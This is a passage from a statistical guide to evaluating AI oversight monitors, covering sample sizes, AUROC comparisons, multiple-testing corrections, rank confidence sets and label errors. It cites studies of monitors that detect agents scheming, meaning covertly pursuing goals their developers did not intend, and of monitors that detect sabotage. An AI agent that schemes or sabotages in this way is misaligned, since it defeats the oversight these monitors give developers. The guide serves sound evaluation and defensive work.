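Extra negatives are more useful when the measure is the TPR at a low FPR. With 50 positives and a monitor that has a TPR of 0.60 and a ROC slope of 10 at 1% FPR, increasing the negatives from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the standard error from 0.076 to 0.070.

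### The minimum detectable difference

The *power* of a test is its probability of finding a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that gives the required power, usually 80%.

At the 5% level, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short on half of all test sets. A normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 20% of the time, so 80% power requires a true gap of

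(1.96 + 0.84) × SE(A − B) = 2.8 × SE(A − B)

If both AUROCs have the same standard error, SE(A − B) is that standard error times √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the two estimates. For AUROCs of about 0.90, the formula gives:

| Positives | Negatives | SE of one AUROC | Detectable gap, r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.097 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
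| 50 | 10,000 | 0.029 | 0.097 | 0.073 | 0.037 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.009 |

The table uses the standard error at an AUROC of 0.90 for both monitors, which is only roughly right for large gaps. Standard errors shrink as the AUROC approaches 1, so the detectable gap depends on whether the second monitor is better or worse. With 50 positives, 1,000 negatives and r = 0.6, the gap is about 0.066 if the second monitor's AUROC is above 0.90 and about 0.086 if it is below.

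If the true gap is 0.03 and the evaluator has only those 50 positives, the test would detect the gap about 21% of the time. An observed gap has to be at least 0.051 to be significant, so a significant result in the right direction would overstate the true gap by at least 70%.

The test set should be large enough to detect a difference the size of the margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more. Showing that two monitors are equivalent takes slightly more cases than detecting a difference between them. If the monitors are truly equal, an equivalence test has 80% power when the margin is 2.9 standard errors of the difference.

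For the TPR at thresholds fixed in advance, Miller's sample-size formula for paired differences gives the number of positives as

m = 7.85 × (d − gap²) / gap²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding and d is the share of positives on which the monitors disagree. If they disagree on 18% of positives, detecting a TPR gap of 0.10 takes about 130 positives, and a gap of 0.05 takes about 560.

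Hanley and McNeil's 1982 sample-size table is unsuitable for monitors that share test cases, because it assumes a one-sided test and a separate test set for each monitor. It lists 176 positives and 176 negatives per monitor, or 704 cases in all, for distinguishing an AUROC of 0.825 from one of 0.90. If the monitors share cases and r = 0.6, even a two-sided test needs only 92 positives and 92 negatives.

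### Estimating the correlation from a pilot

The evaluator can run both monitors on a small labelled pilot set and calculate r from the DeLong covariance matrix.

That value applies only if the full test set has the same mix of positives and negatives. On the nine transcripts used earlier, r was 0.47, but all the covariance came from the negatives. If the same placement variances held in a test set with 50 positives and 1,000 negatives, r would be only 0.06. It is safer to reuse the variances of the placement differences, s²₊ and s²₋, in the DeLong formula with the planned m and n.

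A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of r. With 30 positives and plenty of negatives, an estimate of 0.6 is compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 0.8. The required number of cases is proportional to 1 − r, so it is more than three times as large at 0.3 as at 0.8. Planning for the lower value of r is prudent.

The pilot's observed gap is an even worse guide. With 30 positives, an AUROC of 0.90 and r = 0.6, the gap's standard error is about 0.034, so an observed gap of 0.05 could easily come from a true gap of zero or 0.10.

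Published sample size calculations often use the correlation between the two monitors' scores, which is not the same as r. The table in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* converts this correlation to r.

### Published sample sizes

Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many cases a paired comparison needs when one test has an AUROC of 0.80 and the other is better. They assumed equal numbers of positives and negatives, 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level. These are the numbers required in each class:

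| Gap in AUROC | Continuous scores, correlation 0.8 | Continuous, 0.3 | Discrete scores, 0.8 | Discrete, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 909 | 2,807 | 1,899 | 3,709 |
| 0.04 | 225 | 693 | 474 | 919 |
| 0.06 | 100 | 304 | 211 | 404 |
| 0.08 | 56 | 169 | 118 | 225 |
| 0.10 | 36 | 107 | 76 | 142 |

A gap of 0.02 requires between 909 and 3,709 positives and as many negatives, while a gap of 0.10 requires between 36 and 142 of each. The correlations of 0.3 and 0.8 are between the scores, and correspond to r values of about 0.26 and 0.76 when calculated backwards from the continuous sample sizes.

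The table does not allow for dropout. With Emir and colleagues' allowance for losing 20% of participants, the range for a gap of 0.02 becomes 1,137 to 4,637. A similar allowance makes sense for transcripts if reviewers may fail to agree on a label or a monitor may refuse to score some cases. Some figures in the paper's discussion already include dropout, such as the 413 cases per group for a gap of 0.06 with discrete scores. The paper also compares 9,274 cases for discrete scores with 3,509 for continuous ones, but the first number covers both groups and the second only one.

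Emir and colleagues conclude that continuous scores need 24% to 53% fewer cases than discrete ones. At least part of this difference comes from their use of different variance formulas for the two kinds of score. The formula for discrete scores has no term for the number of possible scores, so a developer who replaces a 1-to-10 scale with probabilities may not be able to reduce the number of cases by this much.

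Equal numbers of positives and negatives are also unrealistic for rare risks. Even with unlimited negatives, the easiest scenario for a gap of 0.02 would need about 660 positives under Hanley and McNeil's planning formula, compared with 909 when the classes are equal.

### When the normal approximation is too optimistic

These calculations assume that estimates follow a normal distribution, which can fail badly on small evaluations. The central limit theorem (CLT) is the usual justification for this assumption, and so for normal intervals of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. In *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 20,000 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With few questions, both normal intervals and percentile bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy much less often than they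 should.

The usual intervals for the difference between two models were still too narrow on small test sets, even when both models answered the same questions. This result came from simulations that drew the models' accuracies and the correlation between them at random. On a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, some intervals based on the normal approximation extended beyond 100%, and others had zero width because the model got every question right or every question wrong.

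Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals for a single accuracy and Bayesian intervals for most other purposes. Bayesian intervals start from a prior distribution for the unknown accuracy. The main simulations give the Bayesian method an advantage, because they draw the true accuracies from the same prior the method assumes. With mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than intervals based on the normal approximation.

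Their result applies directly to a TPR at a fixed threshold, which is accuracy measured on the positives alone. The sample size that matters is therefore the number of positives, however many negatives the test set has. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that normal intervals for high proportions sometimes had coverage of 60% or less with fewer than 50 cases. A simple remedy is the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures before applying the normal formula. For a monitor that catches 28 of 30 positives, the normal interval runs from 0.84 to an impossible 1.02, while the Agresti–Coull interval runs from 0.77 to 0.99.

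Anglin calculates that measuring a TPR of 0.90 to within ±0.05 takes 145 positive cases with a 95% Agresti–Coull interval. If one case in 100 is positive, the evaluator would have to label about 14,500 randomly chosen cases to find that many.

For AUROC the evidence is less direct, because Bowyer and colleagues' experiments don't include it. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, simulated single AUROCs and found a similar but milder failure. With 20 positives, 20 negatives and a true AUROC of 0.90, three standard 95% intervals had coverage of only 88% to 90%. An interval calculated on the *logit* scale, log(θ/(1 − θ)), had coverage of about 95% in the balanced designs. Its limits on that scale are

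logit(θ) ± 1.96 × SE / [θ(1 − θ)]

which the evaluator then converts back to AUROCs. For an AUROC of 0.90 with 50 positives and 1,000 negatives, the ordinary interval is 0.84 to 0.96 and the logit interval is 0.83 to 0.94. The logit interval became slightly too narrow when one class was nine times as large as the other, and it does not exist for an AUROC of exactly 1.

Kottas and colleagues did not study differences between AUROCs. The DeLong test for a difference seems more reliable, probably because the skews of two similar AUROCs partly cancel. It performed well in Chen and colleagues' simulations, although the simulated AUROCs went no higher than about 0.86.

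Hanley and McNeil offer a rough check for higher values of the AUROC, θ. They calculate how many independent positive–negative pairs would give the same standard error as the test set, θ(1 − θ)/SE², and multiply by 1 − θ to get the expected number of wrongly ranked pairs. If this number is below about five, the distribution of the estimated AUROC is noticeably lopsided. With 50 positives and 1,000 negatives, the expected number is about 10 at an AUROC of 0.90 but only 2 at 0.98.

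### When a monitor makes no errors

If a monitor catches all n independent positives in a test set, the 95% upper bound on its true miss rate p is the value at which such a result would have a probability, (1 − p)ⁿ, of only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a monitor catches all 50 positives in a test set, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 5.8%. The usual two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of 7.1%. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 0.1% of positives, with the same one-sided bound, takes 2,995 positives and no misses.

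The same bound also applies to comparisons. If two monitors give the same verdict on all 50 positives, the true share on which they disagree is below 5.8%, with 95% confidence. Their TPRs cannot differ by more than that share, so the gap is also below 5.8 percentage points. To show this way that two TPRs differ by less than 2 percentage points, an evaluator needs 149 positives with no disagreement.

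The bound assumes independent cases. If the 50 positives are five nearly identical runs of each of ten scenarios, n is effectively 10 and the bound rises to 26%.

### Adding cases after seeing the results

Suppose an evaluator tests two monitors on 100 positives, gets p = 0.08 and labels another 100. If the evaluator would have stopped at p < 0.05, the final test is not valid at the 5% level, because a significant result could have arisen by chance in either test. If the monitors are equally good, the probability of finding a false difference is 8.3% with two equally spaced tests, about 14% with five and about 19% with ten. It approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

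This procedure is called *optional stopping*. It also exaggerates differences, since the evaluator tends to stop when the observed gap happens to be large. A developer who collects more data only when the new monitor is behind biases the results in its favour.

Evaluators can still test in stages if they set the schedule in advance and use stricter thresholds. With two equally spaced tests, requiring p < 0.029 at each keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. If the early test only needs to catch very large differences, the evaluator can instead require p < 0.005 at the first test and p < 0.048 at the second. An evaluator who wants to check after every batch needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of confidence intervals that are wider than ordinary ones but remain valid together at every sample size.

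The evaluator can also keep adding cases until SE(A − B) falls to a planned value, without looking at the gap. This barely affects the false positive rate in a reasonably large sample, because the stopping rule does not depend on which monitor is ahead. For the same reason, pilot cases can stay in the final test set if the evaluator used them only to estimate variances. The evaluator should leave them out if the developer also used them to revise a prompt or choose a monitor.

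### Which extra cases to label

For an AUROC comparison, positives from new scenarios usually add the most information. In the earlier example of 40 scenarios with five positive runs each, the design effect reduced the 200 positives to the equivalent of 67 independent ones. Doubling the number of runs per scenario would raise this to only 73, while doubling the number of scenarios would raise it to 133.

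Repeated calls on existing cases can partly substitute for new labels. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable difference from about 13 percentage points to under 8.

When both thresholds are fixed, the most useful cases to label are those that only one monitor flags. Suppose A and B each flag 1,000 of 100,000 unlabelled transcripts, and 700 of these are flagged by both. Labelling the 600 transcripts that only one monitor flagged might reveal 60 positives among A's 300 and 30 among B's 300. A then catches 30 more positives and raises 30 fewer false alarms, and McNemar's test on the 60 and 30 gives p = 0.002. Labelling the other 99,400 transcripts would not change this result. The people labelling the transcripts should not know which monitor flagged each one.

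These labels show which monitor catches more positives, but not what share of all positives either one catches. To estimate that share, the evaluator also has to sample the 98,700 transcripts that neither monitor flagged. If a random 1,000 of them contain no positives, the zero-error bound is 0.3%, which still allows for about 295 missed positives.

Labelling only the cases that an existing monitor flags would bias the comparison, because the test set would miss positives that only the new monitor catches. AUROC also depends on cases that neither monitor flags. An evaluator can label all flagged cases and a random 1% of the rest, but each case from the 1% sample must then count 100 times in the calculation. A single positive in that sample could therefore dominate the result, so the bootstrap has to repeat the weighted calculation in every replicate.

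## Ranking several monitors and choosing the best

Comparing every pair of 16 monitors takes 16 × 15/2 = 120 tests. If all 16 were equally good, about six tests would still be significant at the 5% level. An evaluator who picks the monitor with the highest score will also tend to overestimate how good it is.

The probability of at least one false finding in a group of tests is the *family-wise error rate*. For equally good monitors whose AUROCs have the same standard error and the same correlation for every pair, it grows quickly:

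| Monitors | Pairs | Expected false differences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.3 | 20% |
| 10 | 45 | 2.3 | 63% |
| 16 | 120 | 6 | 85% |

Each monitor appears in 15 of the 120 tests, so the errors are related. With 120 independent tests the rate would be 99.8%.

### Holm's correction and the false discovery rate

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences. With m tests, the evaluator:

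1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest;
2. compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on;
3. stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and treats that one and all larger ones as not significant.

This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. In the joint DeLong test example, the monitors with AUROCs of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.85 had pairwise p-values of 0.011, 0.13 and 0.31. The first p-value is below 0.05/3 = 0.017, so the monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 is significantly better than the one with 0.85. The second is above 0.05/2 = 0.025, so the procedure stops there.

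In a larger example, *B-CARE* (Sabbaghan and Caragea, 2026) tests a monitor that predicts which of a stance classifier's answers are wrong. A stance classifier decides whether a text favours, opposes or takes no position on a topic such as vaccines. The monitor has a language model rate the evidence for each possible stance from 0 to 3 without seeing the classifier's answer. The risk score is the highest rating among the stances the classifier did not choose, minus the rating of the stance it chose. The paper tests the monitor in 12 settings, pairing each of four data sets with each of three classifiers.

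One of their checks compares the full score with a simpler one that uses only the rating of the chosen stance. The full score had a significantly higher AUROC in six of the 12 settings, according to uncorrected 95% intervals. The p-values below are approximations calculated from those intervals, and the last column is explained after the table:

| Setting | p-value | Holm threshold | False discovery rate threshold |
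|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval, three classifiers | all < 0.0001 | 0.0042 to 0.0050 | 0.0042 to 0.0125 |
| COVID, Phi | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| P-Stance, Mistral | 0.016 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| COVID, Gemma | 0.018 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |
| P-Stance, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 |

Holm's correction keeps four of the six gains. The P-Stance result for Mistral misses its threshold, so the procedure stops there.

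The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. To keep it at 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/m, and declares the k smallest p-values significant. Here k is 6, so all six gains are significant. The guarantee is weaker than Holm's because it allows some false findings if their share is small on average. It also requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated in certain ways.

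### Which tests to count

A correction should cover all the comparisons that could have led to the same decision. A developer who wants to know whether any of 15 new monitors beats the current one needs 15 comparisons, because differences among the new monitors don't matter yet. The largest gap is then significant only if it exceeds 2.94 standard errors, compared with 3.53 for all 120 pairs and 1.96 for a single planned test. If the standard error of each difference is 0.014, these thresholds are 0.041, 0.049 and 0.027.

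| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Is this new monitor better than the current one? | One paired test, no correction |
| Which of 15 new monitors beat the current one? | Holm's correction over 15 tests |
| How do all 16 monitors rank? | Holm's correction over all pairs, or rank confidence sets |
| Which of 300 prompts deserve further work? | False discovery rate |

Controlling the false discovery rate suits early screening, where it does little harm if a few of the prompts that advance are useless. It is a poor basis for choosing which monitor to deploy, because the chosen monitor could be one of the false discoveries.

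The first row applies only if the developer chose the pair before seeing any scores, not after looking at a table of all 16.

Holm's correction can be stricter than necessary when the comparisons are strongly correlated, as they are when every new monitor is compared with the same baseline. A bootstrap can account for this correlation. In each resample, the evaluator calculates how far each gap is from its observed value, divides that by the gap's standard error and keeps only the largest absolute result. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 1.96 as the threshold for every comparison.

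### B-CARE's 156 comparisons

Sabbaghan and Caragea also compared B-CARE's AUROC with that of 13 other methods in all 12 settings, for a total of 156 comparisons. They used a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples and no correction for multiple comparisons. B-CARE won 122 comparisons and lost 11, and 23 were undecided. They note that these results do not establish significance across all 156 comparisons taken together, and that an undecided comparison does not show equivalence.

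Chance cannot explain the overall pattern. If B-CARE were exactly as good as every other method, it would be expected to win about four comparisons and lose about four. The undecided results also give a rough estimate of how many wins and losses are false. A comparison between equally good methods ends undecided 95% of the time, so 23 undecided results suggest that at most about 24 comparisons had no true difference. Only about one of those would have produced a false win or loss.

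Many of the wins would survive even a Bonferroni correction over all 156 tests, which requires a gap of 3.6 standard errors. One rival uses the same evidence ratings but only checks whether the classifier's answer has the highest one. The paper's detailed table shows B-CARE ahead of it in all 12 settings, by at least five standard errors each time. (The summary table counts one of these as undecided, so the total may really be 123 wins.)

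The count of 122 is still a poor measure of how good B-CARE is, because it depends on which rivals were included. Two of them, label entropy and variation ratio, have the same AUROC to three decimals in every setting, so their 24 losses to B-CARE are in effect 12 results counted twice. B-CARE had four wins, four losses and four undecided results against each of two measures of the classifier's own uncertainty, its maximum probability and its predictive entropy. A developer who already has the classifier's probabilities would care most about these last 24 comparisons.

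The settings are not independent either. The three classifiers classify the same texts, and B-CARE uses the same evidence ratings for all of them. Predictive entropy had the higher AUROC for all three classifiers on the COVID data, while B-CARE had the higher AUROC for all three on SemEval and P-Stance. For a claim about new data sets, the study has a sample size of four, and correcting for multiple tests cannot make up for so small a sample.

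### Why the best score is too high

The monitor with the highest score is usually good, but it has usually been lucky as well. Suppose k monitors are equally good and their scores have standard error SE and correlation r. On average, the best score exceeds the true value by

excess = e(k) × SE × √(1 − r)

where e(k) is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For a standard error of 0.02:

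| Monitors | e(k) | Excess, r = 0 | Excess, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| 45 | 2.21 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.050 | 0.022 |

Correlation reduces the excess because an easy test set raises all the scores together, which does not help any one monitor rank first. The excess is also smaller when one monitor is clearly the best, because it would rank first without luck.

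Selection also affects comparisons with a monitor that was not part of the search. If ten new monitors are all exactly as good as the current one, the best of them will look significantly better about 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single new monitor.

The standard remedy is to choose the monitor on one set of cases and report its score on another. The luck that helped it win on the first set does not carry over to the second, so the new score is unbiased. Comparing the chosen monitor with the current one on the second set is a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Transcripts of the same scenario should all go into the same set, because otherwise some of the luck carries over.

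Splitting the test data in half makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large and the choice of monitor less reliable. When positives are too scarce to split, the evaluator can correct for the selection mathematically. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) cites 2019 work by Andrews and colleagues that derived confidence intervals for the selected winner.

The second set remains a fair test only if nobody uses it to choose monitors or combinations of monitors. Apollo Research, for example, picked ensembles of judges on the same transcripts it used to score them.

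### Two studies of monitoring prompts

Selection bias is especially likely with prompted monitors, because a new prompt takes almost no effort to write. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, used separate data for selection and reporting. Their monitors look for *scheming*, in which an agent covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They combined 15 prompts with three language models and scored the resulting 45 monitors on synthetic transcripts, 1,000 from each of two generators, STRIDE and Gloom. They then reported results on 7,500 other transcripts, in which agents had worked in real software environments.

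The measure was the partial AUROC for false positive rates up to 20%, scaled so that a random monitor gets 0.1 and a perfect one gets 1. On the test transcripts, the monitor chosen on STRIDE scored 0.866 and the one chosen on Gloom scored 0.853. Neither score has selection bias, because the test transcripts were not used to choose either monitor. Adopting the first monitor because it scored higher on them would reintroduce a little of that bias.

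Storf and colleagues then tried to improve the prompts further. In one approach, people studied a monitor's errors, wrote five variations of the prompt, kept the best and repeated this up to three times. In another, software rewrote the prompts automatically. Refining a minimal prompt improved results on the test transcripts, but refining the best of the 15 prompts mostly brought no gain or made the monitor worse. The one exception was manual refinement on STRIDE, which gave a significant improvement on the test transcripts. They reasonably gave this result little weight because it was one success among several attempts. On Gloom, refining the best prompt raised the score on the synthetic data but not on the test transcripts, so an evaluator who reported only the synthetic results would have counted it as progress.

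The drop in score from synthetic to test transcripts can reflect differences in content as well as selection bias. To check whether the synthetic data were limiting the monitors' performance, Storf and colleagues chose a monitor on 1,000 separate transcripts from the realistic environments. It scored 0.81 on the test set (0.79 to 0.83), no better than the monitors chosen on synthetic data.

Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) took the opposite route and removed parts of a long prompt to see which ones mattered. The full prompt had about 281 lines. Three language models used it to grade 1,094 transcripts of coding agents for severity from 1 to 10. These are the changes in the average distance from the reference severity when one part was removed, where a positive number means worse grading:

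| Part removed | Change in average error |
|---|---|
| Written step-by-step reasoning | +0.254 |
| Severity scale with descriptions | +0.084 |
| Worked example | +0.045 |
| Agent-versus-user instruction | +0.002 |
| Lists of severity factors | +0.001 |
| Definition of the failure | −0.008 |
| Questions about context | −0.017 |
| Lists of acceptable and unacceptable cases | −0.028 |

Apollo Research treated changes smaller than 0.04 (two standard errors) as possible noise. This threshold is about right for one comparison, but with eight independent comparisons, the probability that at least one exceeds it by chance is about 31%. Under Holm's correction, the effects of the reasoning and the severity scale remain significant, but the effect of the worked example, at 2.25 standard errors, does not.

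The summary calls the questions about context "slightly net negative", but the data don't establish this, because the change of −0.017 is less than one standard error. Given the range from −0.057 to 0.023, removing the questions would probably raise the average error by no more than about 0.02, on a base of 0.975. Dropping them is reasonable because a shorter prompt is cheaper.

A single noise limit for all eight cuts is also crude. The estimated effect of a cut has a smaller standard error when the cut changes few scores than when it changes many, and a paired bootstrap for each cut would reflect this difference. Apollo Research then tested joint cuts and shortened prompts on the same transcripts. A developer who picks the best of these versions should measure it again on new transcripts.

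### From pairwise tests to a range of ranks

A leaderboard gives every monitor one rank, even when the data cannot separate them. A *rank confidence set* gives each monitor all the ranks that the data leave open. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, describe a way to build one from pairwise tests. With M monitors, the evaluator runs a one-sided paired test in each direction for every pair, which makes M(M − 1) tests, and applies Holm's correction. For each monitor,

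best possible rank = 1 + number of monitors significantly better than it

worst possible rank = M − number of monitors significantly worse than it

Suppose five monitors have the AUROCs below, and every difference has a standard error of 0.012. There are 20 one-sided tests, and Holm's correction finds six significant differences:

| Monitor | AUROC | Significantly better than | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
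| F | 0.92 | I, J | 1 to 3 |
| G | 0.90 | I, J | 1 to 3 |
| H | 0.89 | J | 1 to 4 |
| I | 0.86 | J | 3 to 4 |
| J | 0.80 | none | 5 |

F has the highest score, but G or H could be the best monitor. J is last with high confidence. We can be 95% confident that all five rank ranges are correct at once. An evaluator who only cares about one monitor's rank can correct for just the comparisons that involve it. This gives a narrower range, but the confidence level then applies only to that monitor's range, not to all five together.

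The ranges depend on every choice made in the pairwise tests, including the unit of resampling. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and asked each question with 100 different prompts. When they treated every answer as independent, each model received one rank. The average scores stayed the same when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, but several ranges overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. The choice of subjects affected the results much more than the wording of the prompts did.

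A very large test set can also make a range too narrow to be useful, because it separates monitors that differ by trivial amounts. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether each lead exceeds a margin, such as two percentage points of accuracy, instead of zero. Monitors that differ by less than the margin then share ranks.

Pairwise tests usually rely on large-sample approximations. Chandra and Xie avoid these by simulating the random errors that could have affected the data. Each plausible set of errors implies a set of true scores, which gives a ranking, and the method keeps every ranking produced this way. The resulting set contains the complete true ranking with at least 95% probability, even in a small sample. This guarantee requires a known error distribution, distinct true scores and a sample size fixed in advance. For monitors that share test cases, the evaluator would have to estimate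 how their errors vary together, which would make the guarantee approximate.

### Ranks that remain valid during an evaluation

Optional stopping makes ordinary rank sets unreliable too. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 questions and recalculated ordinary rank sets 200 times as the results accumulated. At least one of the sets was wrong in 30% of runs with McNemar's test and in 51% with a paired z-test, although both methods stayed below 5% when used only once. Their own method was wrong in 1.6% of runs.

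Their method measures evidence with imaginary bets. For each ordered pair of monitors, a gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets a fixed fraction of what they have that the first monitor will do better on the next case. If the first monitor is not truly better, the gambler's money cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. The method averages the money held by several gamblers, whose stakes range from 3% to 50%.

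In the McNemar example, A caught 14 of the 18 disputed positives and B caught four (p = 0.03). With a stake of 25%, the gambler's money becomes 1.25¹⁴ × 0.75⁴ = 7.2 units, and the average over the five default stakes is 6.3. That is well short of 20, so the betting test does not yet establish a difference. It is stricter because it allows unlimited looks at the data.

To rank more than two monitors, the method starts with a list of all possible orders, including ties. It removes an order once the bets that should fail under that order reach an average of 20 units. Each monitor's confidence set contains the ranks it has in the remaining orders. With at least 95% probability, these sets contain every monitor's true rank at every sample size. Three monitors have 13 possible orders and eight have 545,835, so larger comparisons use a shortcut.

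On MMLU results for 395 language models, Khosravi and Huo determined which models were in the top three using 6.2% of the full evaluation. They stopped evaluating each model as soon as it was clear whether it belonged in that group. Closely matched models take much longer to rank. Halfway through MMLU, their method had ordered only half of the pairs among the top 20 models. These tests defined the true rank as the rank on the full benchmark, so no uncertainty remains after the last question. Inferring ranks on new questions requires the version of the method that treats the questions as a random sample.

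The method needs a score between 0 and 1 for each case, a list of monitors fixed in advance, and cases in an order that does not depend on the results. It therefore suits true positive rates at fixed thresholds but does not apply directly to AUROC, which is an average over pairs of cases. An evaluator could make the method valid for AUROC by matching each positive at random with one unused negative and scoring the pair 1, ½ or 0, but this wastes much of the data because each case is used only once.

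*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) offers a similar guarantee, with ranges that cover the benchmark ranks of all models after every completed round of evaluation. These ranges were the narrowest among the compared methods that achieved the stated coverage.

### Four hallucination detectors on two models

*Does the Ranking Hold?* draws two conclusions about rankings that its data cannot support. The audit tested four detectors of wrong answers on two small language models, with 200 trivia questions for each model. Llama answered 12 questions correctly and Qwen only five, so every AUROC depends mainly on a handful of correct answers:

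| Detector | Llama: AUROC | Rank | Qwen: AUROC | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical baseline | 0.836 | 1 | 0.873 | 3 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 | 2 | 0.856 | 4 |
| Token margin | 0.718 | 3 | 0.887 | 2 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 4 | 0.892 | 1 |

The lexical baseline measures word overlap between repeated answers and takes less compute than the detectors it is compared with. Its intervals overlap with theirs, but that doesn't establish the first conclusion, that they are statistically tied. On Llama, the baseline leads the token margin by 0.118 in AUROC. Judging by the published intervals, that lead would be significant without correction if the two AUROCs had a correlation above about 0.47, and significant after Holm's correction for six pairs if the correlation were above about 0.77. Correlations that high are possible for detectors that scored the same answers, so the comparison is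 undecided.

The audit's preregistered prediction was that the baseline's AUROC would fall inside the interval of at least one expensive detector on at least half of the models. Preregistration normally strengthens a finding, but smaller samples produce wider intervals, so collecting less data made this prediction more likely to succeed.

The second conclusion, that the ranking "actively inverts" between the two models, is based on a Spearman correlation of −0.80 between the two rankings. With only four detectors, a random second ranking would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, a third of the time. Of the 24 possible orders, four give −0.80 or lower and four give 0.80 or higher. A Kendall correlation at least as strong as the audit's −0.667 has the same probability.

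The ranking on Qwen is especially fragile. All four AUROCs lie within 0.036 of each other, and each correct answer counts for a fifth of each AUROC. If semantic entropy had placed one of the five correct answers on the wrong side of 36 more of the 195 wrong answers, it would have dropped from first to last. The audit would show a real reversal only if the baseline beat semantic entropy on Llama and lost to it on Qwen, with both differences significant. The gap on Qwen is 0.019, which would be significant only with a correlation of about 0.99.

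The advice to retest detectors on the model that will run them is still sound, since nothing in the data shows that a ranking on one model holds on another. The audit's scores for each question are public, so anyone can run the paired tests. A more reliable ranking would need many more correct answers. At Qwen's accuracy of 2.5%, collecting 50 correct answers would take about 2,000 questions.

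## Wrong labels and unrepresentative test cases

Every test described so far assumes that the labels are correct and that the test cases are representative of those the monitor will be used on. Confidence intervals and p-values don't account for errors in either assumption. If a labeller overlooks one kind of sabotage, having the same labeller label ten times as many cases will narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

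### Label errors unrelated to the scores

The least harmful label errors are those unrelated to how the monitors scored the case. Let a be the share of labelled positives that are really negatives, b the share of labelled negatives that are really positives, and θ a monitor's true AUROC. A randomly drawn labelled positive and labelled negative can combine in four ways:

| The labelled positive is really | The labelled negative is really | Probability | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
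|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | (1 − a)(1 − b) | θ |
| positive | positive | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| negative | negative | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| negative | positive | ab | 1 − θ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove this formula and a matching one for balanced accuracy in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.02, the factor is 0.88, so true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.90 appear as 0.896 and 0.852. The better monitor still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 0.050 to 0.044. If the standard error stayed the same, a test with 80% power to detect the original gap would have about 69% power to detect the smaller one. Wrong labels usually increase the standard error, which reduces power further. As a + b approaches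 1, every AUROC approaches 0.5. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, a faulty automatic labeller made four detectors look near chance in roughly this way.

The share of labelled positives that are actually negative, a, depends heavily on how rare the risk is. Suppose a labeller recognises every positive but wrongly marks 1% of negatives as positive. On a balanced test set, a is about 0.01. If only 100 of 10,000 cases are positive, the labeller adds 99 false positives to the 100 real ones, so a is about 0.50 and a true AUROC of 0.95 is measured as about 0.73.

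An evaluator who knows a and b can reverse the formula:

true AUROC = [observed AUROC − (a + b)/2] / (1 − a − b)

*Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) applies this correction to labels with noise added to protect privacy, so the privacy setting determines the error rates. With ordinary label errors, the evaluator has to estimate a and b from an audit. The correction doesn't restore any statistical power, because it divides the gap and its standard error by the same number.

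Even unrelated errors can change the order of two monitors at a low FPR. The measured rate is

observed FPR = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

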